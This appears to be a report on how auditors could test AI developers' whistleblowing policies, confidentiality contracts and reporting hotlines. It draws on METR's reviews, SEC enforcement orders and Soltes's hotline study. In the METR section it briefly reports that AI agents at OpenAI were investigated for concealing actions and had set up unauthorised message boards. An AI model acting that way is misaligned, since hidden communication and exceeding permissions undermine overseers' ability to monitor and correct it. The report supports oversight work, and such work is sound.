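| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Interviews and inspections at short notice; rewards for whistleblowers who disclose theft or hidden computing power | Several million dollars a year |

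Staff interviews begin at AAL-1, but the interviews at that level are about how the company is structured. An auditor could learn that a team's manager answers to the head of research without learning that nobody on the team dares to contradict either of them. Brundage and colleagues accept that AAL-1 can't detect differences between a company's documents and its practice, and most deterrents are differences of this kind.

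AAL-2 is the first level that would help auditors much in testing what deters reporting. It adds information about past incidents and escalation logs, which record concerns that staff raised with more senior people. Auditors at this level also ask staff how decisions get made in practice and compare the answers with the policy. They could take a past incident, look for an earlier warning in the log, and ask the people involved whether they had seen the problem coming. Auditors still assume that the teams they examined are typical of the company.

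Only AAL-3 explicitly lets the auditor interview anyone relevant, so the deep access in the first table falls between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 if companies and funders invested in it soon. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI developers. They know the work well, but their organisations could gain from more of it.

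The levels cover safety and security claims in general and don't suit retaliation well. Brundage and colleagues expect audits at the two lower levels to catch honest mistakes more easily than deliberate deception. But a manager who gives a poor review to someone who complained may sincerely think the person has become difficult. Although the manager has hidden nothing, the review may look ordinary to an auditor who doesn't know about the complaint.

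### Internal and external auditors

A company can also set up an internal audit function, which checks its governance, risk management and controls on behalf of the board. Gomez and colleagues describe how a frontier developer might do this. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must already make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage systemic risks, and the results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The Code doesn't specify who does the assessing.

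Internal auditors are meant to have access to everything, including staff interviews and incident records, whereas external auditors have to negotiate it. An internal audit also keeps sensitive information inside the company. Gomez and colleagues rate audits of governance, which include how concerns get passed up, as cheaper and less disruptive than audits of models, and they expect the findings to stay valid for longer. That may not be true of findings about staff's willingness to speak. If the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed are right about the chilling effect, a few meetings in one day can make last month's interviews out of date.

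Independence is harder for internal auditors because, although they report to the board, they work for the company whose managers they assess. Gomez and colleagues cite the researcher Schuett's concern that genuine independence is difficult to keep in fast-moving, founder-led companies. A company can hire outside specialists to work under an internal head of audit, or outsource the whole function, but each step towards independence increases the amount of sensitive information that leaves the company.

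External auditors aren't automatically independent. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, which removes one conflict of interest. But NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. An auditor who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient.

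It isn't clear whether staff would trust an internal or an external auditor more. Someone who fears management may see an internal auditor as part of it, and some of the insiders AIWI interviewed already suspected that their company's channel was a trap. But talking to a colleague in internal audit is unlikely to break a confidentiality rule, while contact with outsiders was part of the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals. SB 53 also favours internal auditors, because an internal auditor, unlike an external one, could be a covered employee with authority to investigate.

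A company could use both internal auditors and an outside auditor. The internal auditors could assemble the complete log and personnel records, and the outside auditor could choose which cases to examine and interview the people involved. The outside auditor should also check whether the internal auditors' findings reach the board.

### What METR could ask at OpenAI and Anthropic

Two reviews by METR in 2026 give an idea of what outsiders have been able to see. Neither questioned staff about reporting.

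The first, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They had agreed with the company on seven questions about the AI agents and the test the agents were taking, such as what instructions the agents had received and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. All other questions were out of scope, including how well OpenAI had investigated the incident.

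METR asked nine OpenAI researchers in some depth what they made of the agents' behaviour and how the company had put together the data, and found them forthcoming. Several said the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, two months before the attack. The researchers may have learned this only afterwards, but if any of them noticed it at the time, an auditor of internal reporting would want to know whom they told and what happened next.

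The terms also let METR publish the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It stands by its conclusions, but disclosed that it depends on good relationships with developers, and that worry about discouraging them from inviting outsiders in future affected its judgment calls in drafting and editing. An auditor who had found evidence of retaliation would feel the same pressure, probably more strongly.

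For the second review, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had much less access. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relied solely on the company's internal version of that report, without staff interviews. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but did neither. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered the risk of sabotage by models, drew on written answers and interviews with key employees.

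Anthropic has since given METR far more access. On 15 October 2026, it announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Under another high-access arrangement, Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. That review assessed the risks of AI speeding up AI research, so METR still used the wider access to study a question about models.

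One of the remaining restrictions, according to NDTV, is that METR's team can't see legally privileged information. Lawyers often handle complaints of retaliation, and privilege can cover their advice and parts of an investigation. An auditor with nearly all of an employee's access might be unable to read the file on whether a manager punished someone for reporting a risk. The auditor could still ask for the dates of the report, the next performance review and any change in pay, which don't become privileged just because a lawyer later looks at them.

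The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. An auditor testing what deters reporting would need these interviews more than almost anything else, because few people will say they fear a manager when a manager is present.

### The auditor as a channel

An employee may use a conversation with an auditor to report a risk, which makes the auditor a reporting channel even if no one planned it. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This is better than leaving staff to guess whether they may talk.

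Even if Mara is encouraged to tell an auditor about the 80 refusals, she needs to know whether the auditor may repeat it to her manager and whether showing the transcripts breaks a rule. She may also not know who will hear about it. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) describes METR's team as bound by agreements and separated from METR's other staff, so a person who tells someone else at METR may not have told the team.

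The company and the auditor should therefore agree written rules and send them to all staff before the first interview. At a minimum, the rules should cover these points:

- which confidential information staff may share with the auditor, and through which apps or accounts;
- whether staff need a manager's permission to talk, which they shouldn't;
- who will learn their names, and a promise that the company won't try to work out who said what;
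- what the auditor will do about an urgent danger, including one that would be hard to describe without identifying the source;
- what happens to a manager who retaliates.

Urgency is the hardest of these. Mara's company plans to release its model in five days, while the auditor's findings might come out in three months. The faulty score stands if the auditor keeps Mara's confidence and does nothing, but her manager can guess who talked if the auditor warns the company. The auditor should explain this choice, and the gap in SB 53's protection, before Mara starts talking.

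Staff who trust the auditor may report risks to the auditor and stop using the company's own channels, which will still be there after the auditor leaves. But their conversations with the auditor produce unusually good evidence. If an employee describes a risk that the company never heard about, the auditor has found an actual case of silence and can ask why the employee didn't report it.

### What a clean result is worth

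Suppose an auditor privately asks 20 randomly chosen employees whether they would formally report a faulty test that their manager had approved. The auditor has to decide how many must say yes for the company to pass.

To see why this decision should come first, imagine 200 developers. In 100 of them, the healthy ones, most people who see a risk report it. In the other 100, the fearful ones, many keep quiet. An auditor who knows nothing else about a company would give it a 50% chance of being healthy. Suppose the answers would come out like this:

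| Employees who say yes | Healthy companies | Fearful companies | Chance that such a company is healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 20 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| 12 to 15 | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 0 to 11 | 10 | 40 | 20% |

Suppose an auditor tests 100 healthy companies and 100 fearful ones. With a pass mark of 16, 80 healthy companies and 20 fearful ones pass, so passing raises the probability that a company is healthy from 50% to 80%. With a pass mark of 12, 90 healthy companies and 60 fearful ones pass, so passing raises the probability only to 60%.

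Suppose a company scores 13 out of 20. An auditor who had committed to a pass mark of 16 would have to report a failure. An auditor who had set no mark might, in good faith, call the result clean because 13 is a clear majority and the staff were helpful. Readers who assumed the test was demanding would then think the company was 80% likely to be healthy, when the right figure for a score of 13 is 20%.

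Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria and keep companies from gaming them. These aims can conflict if the auditor announces the criteria early, because a company that knows the question and the pass mark can prepare its staff. The auditor could instead give the criteria to an independent person before the first interview and publish them with the results.

Running a weak test twice probably helps less than running two independent tests, because employees who hid their fear in the first interview would have the same reason to hide it in the second. If the results were independent, passing twice with the lower mark would raise the probability of health to 69%, so the real figure is probably lower.

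Nobody knows the real pass rates for tests like these, but an auditor can ask beforehand how often a fearful company would pass. Fearful companies would nearly always pass some tests. If 98 of 100 healthy companies and 95 of 100 fearful ones had a written policy against retaliation, finding that policy would raise the probability that a company is healthy from 50% to only 51%.

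## Checking employment contracts and company reporting policies

Reading contracts and policies requires less access than any other useful test of what deters staff, because a company can hand over the documents without letting anyone into its systems. If it refuses, an auditor can ask former staff for their own agreements, although some agreements forbid signers from showing them to anyone.

### Collecting and marking the documents

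The auditor should ask for every document that binds anyone who works on the company's models, including old versions that are still in force.

| Document | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Employment and confidentiality agreements | How widely they define confidential information, and whom staff may share it with |
| Equity plans and grant letters | Powers to cancel someone's shares or keep them out of share sales |
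| Exit, severance and settlement agreements | Non-disparagement clauses, waivers of whistleblower awards, statements that the signer has filed no complaint |
| Contractor, supplier and outside-tester agreements | Whether the worker can contact the developer directly |
| Policies on leaks, devices and messaging apps | Bans wide enough to cover a safety report or a talk with an auditor |
| Notices to witnesses in internal investigations | Orders to discuss the matter with nobody |
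| Reporting policy and staff handbook | Exceptions to the confidentiality rules, and any statement that policies create no legal rights |

The auditor should choose names from a list of current and former workers and compare the contracts they signed with the company's templates. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said that its agreements contain no non-disparagement clauses, except where it and an employee have agreed not to criticise each other. An auditor who saw only OpenAI's standard contract would miss those exceptions.

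Next, the auditor marks every term that forbids, delays (usually by requiring approval) or penalises a disclosure, or that requires the worker to notify the company. Beside each mark, the auditor notes whom the term binds, which recipients it affects, and whether another document makes an exception. If two documents conflict, the auditor also needs to know which one prevails, because a generous reporting policy may give workers little protection if the employment contract overrides it.

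OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy of January 2026 shows why auditors have to read a company's rules together. It lets staff report to any public authority without telling the company, but its examples of misconduct include using communication channels the company hasn't approved, disclosing confidential information to third parties without authorisation, and taking documents outside its IT system "unless protected by law". An evaluator who wants to send test transcripts to a regulator must first work out whether the law protects those particular files. The policy's protection for outside reports doesn't extend to independent researchers. Nine months later, by Korbak's account, OpenAI's reasons for dismissing him included the use of unapproved channels.

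Each of these rules has a sensible purpose. An auditor can accept a ban on leaks, but should check whether someone with a genuine concern could tell what the ban covers.

### Wording that the SEC has penalised

The best guide to obstructive wording comes from financial regulation. Since 2011, Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has prohibited anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell the SEC about a possible breach of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, can break the rule. The SEC's orders cover each kind of term an auditor would mark:

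| Company and year | What the agreement required | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| KBR, 2015 | Witnesses in internal investigations needed the legal department's approval before discussing them outside, or risked dismissal | $130,000 |
| BlueLinx, 2016 | Departing staff had to notify the legal department before disclosing company information, and to give up any whistleblower award | $265,000 |
| Monolith Resources, 2023 | Departing staff had to give up any whistleblower award | $225,000 |
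| D. E. Shaw, 2023 | Staff could not disclose confidential information to outsiders, with no exception for the SEC, and leavers had to state that they had filed no complaint | $10 million |
| J.P. Morgan Securities, 2024 | Clients who accepted a settlement could answer the SEC's questions but could not approach it themselves | $18 million |

The SEC penalised KBR for the wording of its agreement alone; it knew of nobody who had kept quiet because of the agreement and of no attempt to enforce it. D. E. Shaw told its staff in 2017 that they were free to talk to regulators, but left terms that contradicted this in its agreements for years. Auditors should therefore read the contracts even if they find a memo telling staff they can talk to regulators.

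These companies settled, so the orders show how the SEC interprets its rule, but a court might disagree. Monolith was a private company, so an AI developer doesn't need to be listed on a stock exchange to break the rule. However, the rule covers only communication with the SEC about securities law. Mara's 80 refusals would come under it only if, for instance, her company had used the faulty 33% to mislead investors. Her report to a safety officer isn't covered either. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) adds that people who report only internally have no protection from retaliation under the Dodd-Frank Act, the law behind the SEC's whistleblower programme.

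Other laws fill some of the gap. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) points out that California's section 1102.5 also prohibits employers from adopting policies that stop staff from reporting violations of any law. Interfering with reporting may carry criminal risk too, and *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a guide for employers by the law firm Debevoise, warns that a Department of Justice programme that pays whistleblowers has increased that risk.

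In July 2024, two months after OpenAI's exit agreements became public, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the company's contracts. They alleged that its non-disparagement clauses made no exception for disclosures to the SEC, that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that staff had to give up whistleblower awards. All three terms resemble ones in the table. According to Transformer, OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators. Even if that is true, the complaint could be justified, because a badly drafted clause can obstruct reports without anyone intending it to. The Information mentions the request to the SEC but doesn't report a result.

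### A checklist for the reporting policy

After marking up the contracts, the auditor can check the company's reporting policy. The table applies nine questions to the two policies that frontier developers have published in full. The Anthropic column combines AIWI's account of the first version in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) with the Future of Life Institute's assessment of a later version in *AI Safety Index* (2026).

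| Question | OpenAI, 12 January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 and 24 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it? | Employees, interns, agents and the extended workforce | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners |
| Which concerns count? | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that its AI could cause harm | Suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Can people report anonymously? | Yes, and the company can reply | Yes, through an outside provider |
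| Who handles a report? | Compliance, with experts for safety concerns; other teams for some misconduct | The officer who runs the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| What about conflicts of interest? | A check before it assigns a misconduct case; no separate route for reports about senior leaders | Reports about the officer go to the company's president |
| Are there deadlines? | For misconduct only | None found |
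| Can people appeal? | No | None found |
| What protection is there? | A ban on retaliation, and a possible check 30–45 days after some investigations | A ban on retaliation |
| Does the company publish statistics? | No commitment | No commitment, but it promises monitoring and outside reviews |

A policy can earn a "yes" on the checklist and still contain an important exception. OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes subtle acts such as isolating someone, which is better than only banning dismissal, but it excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A manager who gives a poor review to someone who complained will probably call it honest feedback. The auditor should note the exception and later check actual performance reviews.

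The auditor should also compare the policy with the company's legal duties. In January 2026, AIWI found that OpenAI's policy didn't mention several of SB 53's requirements, including the monthly updates, quarterly reports and annual notice. OpenAI may still do all of these, but an employee who has read only the policy wouldn't know to expect a monthly update, or to complain if none came.

Auditors can easily forget to check whether a reporting policy is enforceable, because the relevant sentence is usually in another document, such as the employee handbook. Most American technology workers are employed "at will", meaning the company can dismiss them without giving a reason. AIWI warns that a promise in a company policy doesn't normally give employees a right they can enforce in court. If the handbook confirms this, staff have only the protection the law already gives them, however strongly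 the policy is worded.

### What the other companies publish

Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft have published much less about how staff can report AI risks. The Future of Life Institute collected its evidence on Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI until 3 June 2026.

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Google's code of conduct, which covers employees and the extended workforce, sets out reporting channels and bans retaliation. In the 2025 survey, Google answered that it had a public policy and linked to this code. But Google's detailed whistleblowing rules are in internal policies that outsiders can't read.

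Meta's 2024 code of conduct refers to a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that isn't publicly available, though the company's harassment policy and reporting line are public. Meta told the institute that it was developing a procedure for reporting AI risks, under which anonymous reports would go to its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk.

xAI publishes no policy. It does state that employees have whistleblower protections for telling government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. Someone who found a serious but less urgent fault would learn nothing from this about whom to tell inside the company.

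Microsoft's safety framework covers reporting only in the short promise that earned it 75% for "speak-up culture". Unlike the others, Microsoft publishes annual whistleblowing statistics, which the institute cites as good practice. These statistics cover the whole company, so auditors can learn little from them about the people who test its AI models.

An auditor should save a dated copy of every text, because a company can replace a policy on its website without keeping the old one there. Even the institute's index gives conflicting dates for Anthropic's policy, February 2026 in one place and 24 March in another.

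### How outsiders have scored the policies

Three outside groups have rated what companies publish or say about reporting, and their results disagree sharply.

| Company | AIWI, transparency | Future of Life Institute, policy quality, July 2026 | *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, speak-up culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Level 1 in part, since December 2025 | 5.7 out of 10 | 90% |
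| OpenAI | Level 1 | 5.4 | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | Level 0 | 5.6 | 10% or less |
| Meta | Level 0 | 4.7 | 10% or less |
| xAI | Level 0 | 1.0 | 75% |
| Microsoft | Not rated | Not rated | 75% |

AIWI rates only how much a company discloses. At Level 0, a company states that it has a policy and perhaps gives a contact address. Level 1 requires the company to publish the policy itself, including its scope, procedures and protections. Level 2 requires evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, how many people left after reporting, and whether staff trust the channel. No company in AIWI's table has reached Level 2, though a company could do so by publishing poor results, since AIWI doesn't judge the content. AIWI's rating page still lists Anthropic's policy as unpublished, although AIWI announced the policy's publication in December 2025.

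AIWI's assessment of OpenAI's revised policy judges its content. The policy had grown from three pages to 13, and AIWI found that it at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. OpenAI had strengthened the compliance team's role, made AI safety a separate category and set deadlines. AIWI still wanted an appeals process, clearer independence from the legal and human resources departments, and published results. When AIWI discussed its earlier findings with OpenAI's leadership, they said a revision was already under way, so AIWI can't claim credit for all the changes.

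The Future of Life Institute scores companies from 0 to 10 on 29 items, in five groups covering channels, protections, investigations, governance of the system and AI safety. It uses published documents and companies' answers to its questionnaire, and gives 0 where it finds no information, which helps companies that answer. Google's detailed policies aren't public, but it scored higher than OpenAI. Meta's average rose from 2.2 in the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) to 4.7 in July 2026, after Meta answered the questionnaire. Its score for AI safety provisions rose from 0 to 8, although Meta was still developing its procedure for AI risks.

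The small differences between the top three companies' scores mean very little. In July 2026, the institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way communication, which appears to be a mistake because OpenAI's policy states that the company can exchange messages with anonymous reporters. Full marks on this item would raise OpenAI's average from 5.4 to 5.6, almost level with Anthropic's. The institute also gave OpenAI 10 for a separate channel for reports about senior executives, which AIWI had listed as missing from the same policy.

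Questionnaire answers can also change in ways that outsiders can't check. In July 2025, xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no anonymous reporting and that management had to approve investigations. By November, it reported that staff could report anonymously and that investigators could act independently. But it now listed only violations of law as concerns the policy covered, whereas in July it had listed four kinds, including credible safety concerns and pressure to compromise safety standards. xAI might have rewritten its policy, or a different person might have filled in the form.

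The speak-up scores come from one of 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Researchers at SaferAI, a risk management organisation, read only each company's safety framework and looked for a commitment to let staff raise concerns safely. On their scale, 75% means a company addressed a criterion well and in substantial detail. xAI and Microsoft each scored 75% for a short statement, whereas OpenAI scored 25% because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy without promising to protect staff from retaliation. OpenAI makes that promise in the policy itself, which the researchers didn't count.

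Comparing just the frameworks treats every company alike, but the researchers acknowledge that they score only whether a commitment is present, not whether it is well designed or whether the company keeps it. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that got 90% on this criterion.

An auditor would do better to use the institute's 29 items as a list of questions and ignore the averages. Quoting a sentence beside each item would show readers how little a company had promised, which they can't see from a score of 75%. It also helps to compare AI companies with companies in other industries. AIWI cites a study of more than 70 companies' reporting systems in the Netherlands that ranked Google among the bottom three, and another that found 54% of 70 Dutch companies published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

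### Why staff may be afraid despite a good policy

AIWI called OpenAI's January 2026 policy the most comprehensive of any frontier developer's. According to Korbak, former colleagues were afraid to raise safety concerns after the October dismissals. Both assessments could be right, because AIWI was judging the policy's text and the colleagues were reacting to what had happened to people they knew.

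Even people who praise a policy may hesitate to rely on it. In the same assessment, AIWI advised insiders at any frontier developer to consult an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern internally. The Future of Life Institute called Meta's policy scores reasonable but found that the company had undermined them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former employee who wrote a critical book about Facebook. According to Transformer, Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her from promoting the book. An engineer at Meta might reasonably wonder what the company would do to other critics, even though the case had nothing to do with testing AI models.

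Companies also tend to improve their policies after a scandal. AIWI gives Volkswagen, Apple and OpenAI as examples. Staff at a company with an unusually thorough policy may therefore have had more reason than usual to be afraid, and they can easily remain afraid after the policy improves.

### Repairing a confidentiality clause

Suppose Mara's employment contract contains this invented clause:

> You must not disclose Confidential Information, including information about the safety or testing of our models, to anyone outside your team without written approval from the Legal Department. You must tell the Legal Department at once if anyone, including a government body, asks you for such information. If you breach this clause, we may dismiss you and cancel your shares, whether or not they have vested. Nothing in this clause limits rights protected by law.

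An auditor would mark all four kinds of obstacle in the clause. It forbids disclosure outside the team, which would stop Mara from taking her 80 refusals to the safety officer. Asking for approval would delay a report due within five days. She would have to tell the company if a regulator contacted her, and she could lose her job and shares.

Much of this may be unenforceable. California law bars employers from using a contract to stop someone in Mara's position from reporting a breach of the safety framework to the Attorney General or to a manager with authority over her. The approval and notice requirements also resemble those at KBR and BlueLinx, so the SEC might object if the matter involved investors.

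The clause can still deter Mara, because she has to decide whether to report before any court rules on it. Suppose she has $600,000 in vested shares and is 95% sure that the company couldn't take them. The remaining 5% chance is an expected loss of $30,000, not counting legal fees or a year spent in a dispute. She risks none of this if she says nothing. The clause would deter her just as much if the company never intended to enforce it.

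The last sentence of the clause might help the company in court, but it doesn't help Mara much, because she would need to work out whether the law protects her particular report. It also does nothing for a colleague whose report the law doesn't cover.

A repaired version could read:

> You must keep our confidential information secret, with these exceptions. If you honestly believe there is a safety or security risk, or a breach of law or company policy, you may report it to any manager, the compliance team, the anonymous line or a board member. You may also report it to any government authority, your own lawyer or an auditor we have appointed. You may share the information they need to understand the problem, answer their questions and accept any award. You do not need permission and do not have to tell us. We will not dismiss you, cancel your shares or sue you for such a report, even if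 you are mistaken. This paragraph overrides anything different in our other agreements and policies.

Mara could now quickly see that she may tell the safety officer, and that she wouldn't lose the shares if she guessed wrong about the missing answers. The company could still take action under the contract if she gave its training methods to a rival. It might reasonably ask staff to send sensitive files through a secure system, provided managers couldn't use it to see who had reported.

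The repaired clause doesn't allow her to go to the press. Some critics would want an exception for cases where the company and the authorities have both ignored a report, as EU law provides. An auditor should record the restriction even if the company has good reasons for it.

Changing the template would protect only people who sign the new one. The company would also have to release everyone who had signed the old clause, including people who have left. BlueLinx agreed in its settlement to try to contact its former employees. An auditor can check whether a developer has done the same by asking some of its former staff whether they received a letter releasing them from the clause.

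## Testing whether a reporting channel works

A company can have a well-written reporting policy and a hotline number that nobody answers. An auditor can discover this by using the channel, but few organisations seem to check. The ACFE and The IIA, associations of fraud examiners and internal auditors, surveyed their members worldwide in 2022 and 2023 for *Building a Best-in-Class Whistleblower Hotline Program*. Only 39% of the hotline programmes those members described had formal audits.

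### Soltes's test of American companies

The best evidence on what such a test can find comes from a study by Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), published in final form as *Paper Versus Practice* (2020). Soltes drew 250 companies at random from 685 large and mid-sized companies listed in the United States. US law requires listed companies to accept anonymous complaints about accounting, so all 250 should have had a working channel.

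Soltes first checked whether he could reach the channels. He followed the web links and called the phone lines, where he asked whether he could report anonymously and then said he would call back. He found at least one obstacle at 49 companies, or 20%. He could not check another 19 companies, for reasons such as contact details being kept behind a staff login.

Most of the 53 obstacles were on the web. Twenty links led only to a general page of the outside firm that ran the hotline, and people who phoned that firm were told to ask their employer for the right address. Two companies had disconnected phone lines, and four had email addresses that bounced messages. One email line described as anonymous accepted messages only from company accounts. At another company, an employee told Soltes he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and offer to take an anonymous report.

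Soltes also read the companies' codes of conduct and found that 33 (13%) discouraged anonymity, for example by encouraging people to identify themselves. Companies with signs of weak financial controls did this more often, as did those with more recent violations. Obstacles, however, were more common at companies with signs of strong controls. Soltes suggests that many channels worked when they were new and then decayed because nobody maintained them. If so, an auditor could easily find a hotline that no longer works at a conscientious company.

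He then sent the companies four questions about possible misconduct, in random order over two months:

| Subject | What the message asked about | Sent | No answer within two weeks | Average days to first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery | A city council member, who could influence later zoning decisions, wants to use the company's car park for a child's school | 152 | 15 (10%) | 5.1 |
| Financial manipulation | Holding back invoices | 161 | 12 (7%) | 4.1 |
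| Harassment | A photograph shows a co-worker at a neo-Nazi rally with a swastika sign | 164 | 19 (12%) | 4.2 |
| Discrimination | A manager gives a client's account to staff who drink with the client, and the writer doesn't drink for religious reasons | 161 | 18 (11%) | 5.3 |

Soltes sent these questions only by web form and email, so they went to fewer than 250 companies. He ignored automatic replies and counted a question as unanswered if the company closed it without responding. Companies answered 574 of the 638 questions in time, just under 90%, although the working paper reports it as "more than 90%". Soltes concludes that companies disregard reports less often than critics allege.

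Quick answers were not always good ones. Most companies asked for more information about the car park, but 46 gave a definite answer without it, split almost evenly between yes and no. Some companies thought that holding back invoices might be fraud, while others considered it ordinary cash management. Two told the writer to take the matter to human resources.

### Safeguards and limits

Soltes sent companies questions about events that had not happened. His university's ethics board decided this was not human-subjects research, because he was studying companies, not people. The university's lawyers were more worried, because a company might sue if a false statement cost it money.

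Soltes therefore asked about things that might happen, used words such as "suppose", and gave too little detail to prompt an expensive investigation. If a form required him to say who he was, he chose the default option of employee and added that he did not want to state his position. He never supplied further details, and he agreed not to name the companies. These safeguards protected the companies more than the staff, who had not agreed to take part and spent time answering questions about invented problems.

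The study measured whether people could reach the channels and how the companies responded. It can't show whether staff dare to use the channels, because Soltes had no job at these companies and no manager who might find out. He also stopped after the companies' replies, so he couldn't see how well they would have investigated.

A two-week limit is also too lenient for an AI developer. The average first reply took 4.7 days, and in Mara's case the company plans to release its model in five days. She could use a channel that does well in Soltes's test and still not get a reply until the day of the release.

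### Getting permission

Some AI developers' channels are open only to staff, so an auditor can't test them from outside as Soltes did. The auditor needs written consent from the board or from a small informed group, such as the audit committee chair and an outside lawyer. Nobody who receives, sorts or investigates reports should know what the test reports will say or when they will arrive. The consent should also protect any employee who lends the auditor an account, since doing so would normally break the company's rules.

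One member of the group should hold a sealed list of the test reports and be reachable at any hour. Investigators would check with this person before searching someone's files, suspending anyone or notifying an authority. If the company requires this check in every case, the check doesn't reveal that a particular report is a test.

The auditor should avoid inventing a critical safety incident, because California requires developers to report such incidents and a convincing test could lead the company to file a false notice.

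### Writing and sending the reports

The concerns have to look like ones that staff would actually raise. Soltes showed his drafts to experienced compliance officers, who thought the first versions too precise and too well formatted. Former evaluators could do the same for an auditor. A test report might read:

> Suppose one of our evals marks the model wrong when it won't answer. Can we still use the score to decide on safeguards? People say it's always been done this way, and I don't know who to ask.

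This message contains no accusation and mentions no real test, but a handler has to find someone who understands evaluations to answer it. Before sending it, the auditor should write down what a competent response would include. For this message, a competent handler would at least involve an evaluation expert and ask whether a release depends on the score.

Other test reports could describe a contractor's login that still works after a project has ended, or a risk report that went to fewer employees than the safety framework promises. At least one should fit two of the company's categories, as Mara's does, so auditors can see whether it gets stuck between them. The people who run hotlines may have little practice with technical reports. Soltes cites figures from NAVEX, a large hotline operator, showing that 72% of reports in 2016 concerned workplace matters such as harassment and only 2%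 concerned accounting or auditing.

The auditor should try every route the company offers, including the web form, phone line, email address, compliance officer and board member, using the contact details staff receive. Some reports should come from a personal phone or computer, because a channel that works only on the company's network offers little anonymity. The auditor should also submit reports as different kinds of worker, such as a safety researcher, a product engineer and a supplier's contractor. If the form rejects the contractor, the auditor has found a group that can't use the channel, though the company may not have broken any law.

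Soltes gave up submitting his questions by phone because the written record depended so much on who took the call. An auditor would want to measure that variation. Reading the same concern to three operators and comparing their notes would show whether they record a technical point correctly.

A sudden increase in reports would also reveal the test. NAVEX's clients received a median of 1.4 reports per 100 employees in 2016. At that rate, a developer with 2,000 employees would receive about 28 reports a year, or roughly five in two months. Twenty test reports in two months would be obvious. Even spread over a year, they would make up 20 of about 48 reports.

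For each report, the auditor records five things:

| Measure | How to check it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Compare the message sent with the entry in the company's case system | The operator's notes leave out the refusals |
| Time to reply | Count the days until a person responds, and until someone acts | An automatic thank-you, then silence |
| Competence of triage | Compare the handler's decision with the response written down beforehand | A security flaw goes to human resources |
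| Protection of identity | See what the form demands, who opened the case and whether anyone tried to identify the writer | A manager asks who sent it |
| Escalation | Note who saw the report, how senior they were and when they saw it | A report about an executive goes to that executive |

The auditor can measure replies without inside access but needs the case files for most other tests. Problems with identity and escalation do occur. In the survey by ACFE and The IIA, an American internal auditor complained that managers sometimes respond to a report by asking, "Who filed the complaint?" A Canadian fraud examiner who had reviewed many companies' systems often found that a compliance officer who answered to the chief executive judged whether a complaint had merit. The board might never learn of complaints this officer dismissed.

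After the last reply arrives, the auditor should tell the handlers which reports were tests. The company then marks those reports as tests in its records so that they don't distort the quarterly reports to directors that California requires. It also confirms in writing that nobody is under suspicion because of them. Disciplining a handler over one missed test would be a mistake, because the others might start looking for tests instead of reading reports.

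### What test reports cost

If investigators spend six hours on each test report, twenty reports would take 120 hours, or three weeks of one person's work. In the days before a launch, that could delay the response to a real concern. Phrasing the test as a hypothetical, as Soltes did with "suppose," saves much of this time, but a company can answer without investigating anything, so the auditor learns less.

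A test can also harm an innocent person. If the message about refusals arrived at Mara's company, investigators might connect it with her team's biological-weapons test and suspect her manager of hiding a fault. Or they might decide that Mara wrote the message, because only three people had opened the transcripts. The auditor should therefore choose faults that don't match any current project, which requires help from someone in the informed group who knows what the teams are doing.

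Testing a channel with fake reports can damage staff's trust in it, and this harm is the hardest to measure. Some insiders already suspect that the channel is a trap, and news of fake reports could seem to confirm it. Staff may also worry that a handler will dismiss a real report as another test. The company can reduce both fears by announcing that an outside auditor sometimes tests the channel, that the tests assess the people handling reports, and that handlers must treat every report as real.

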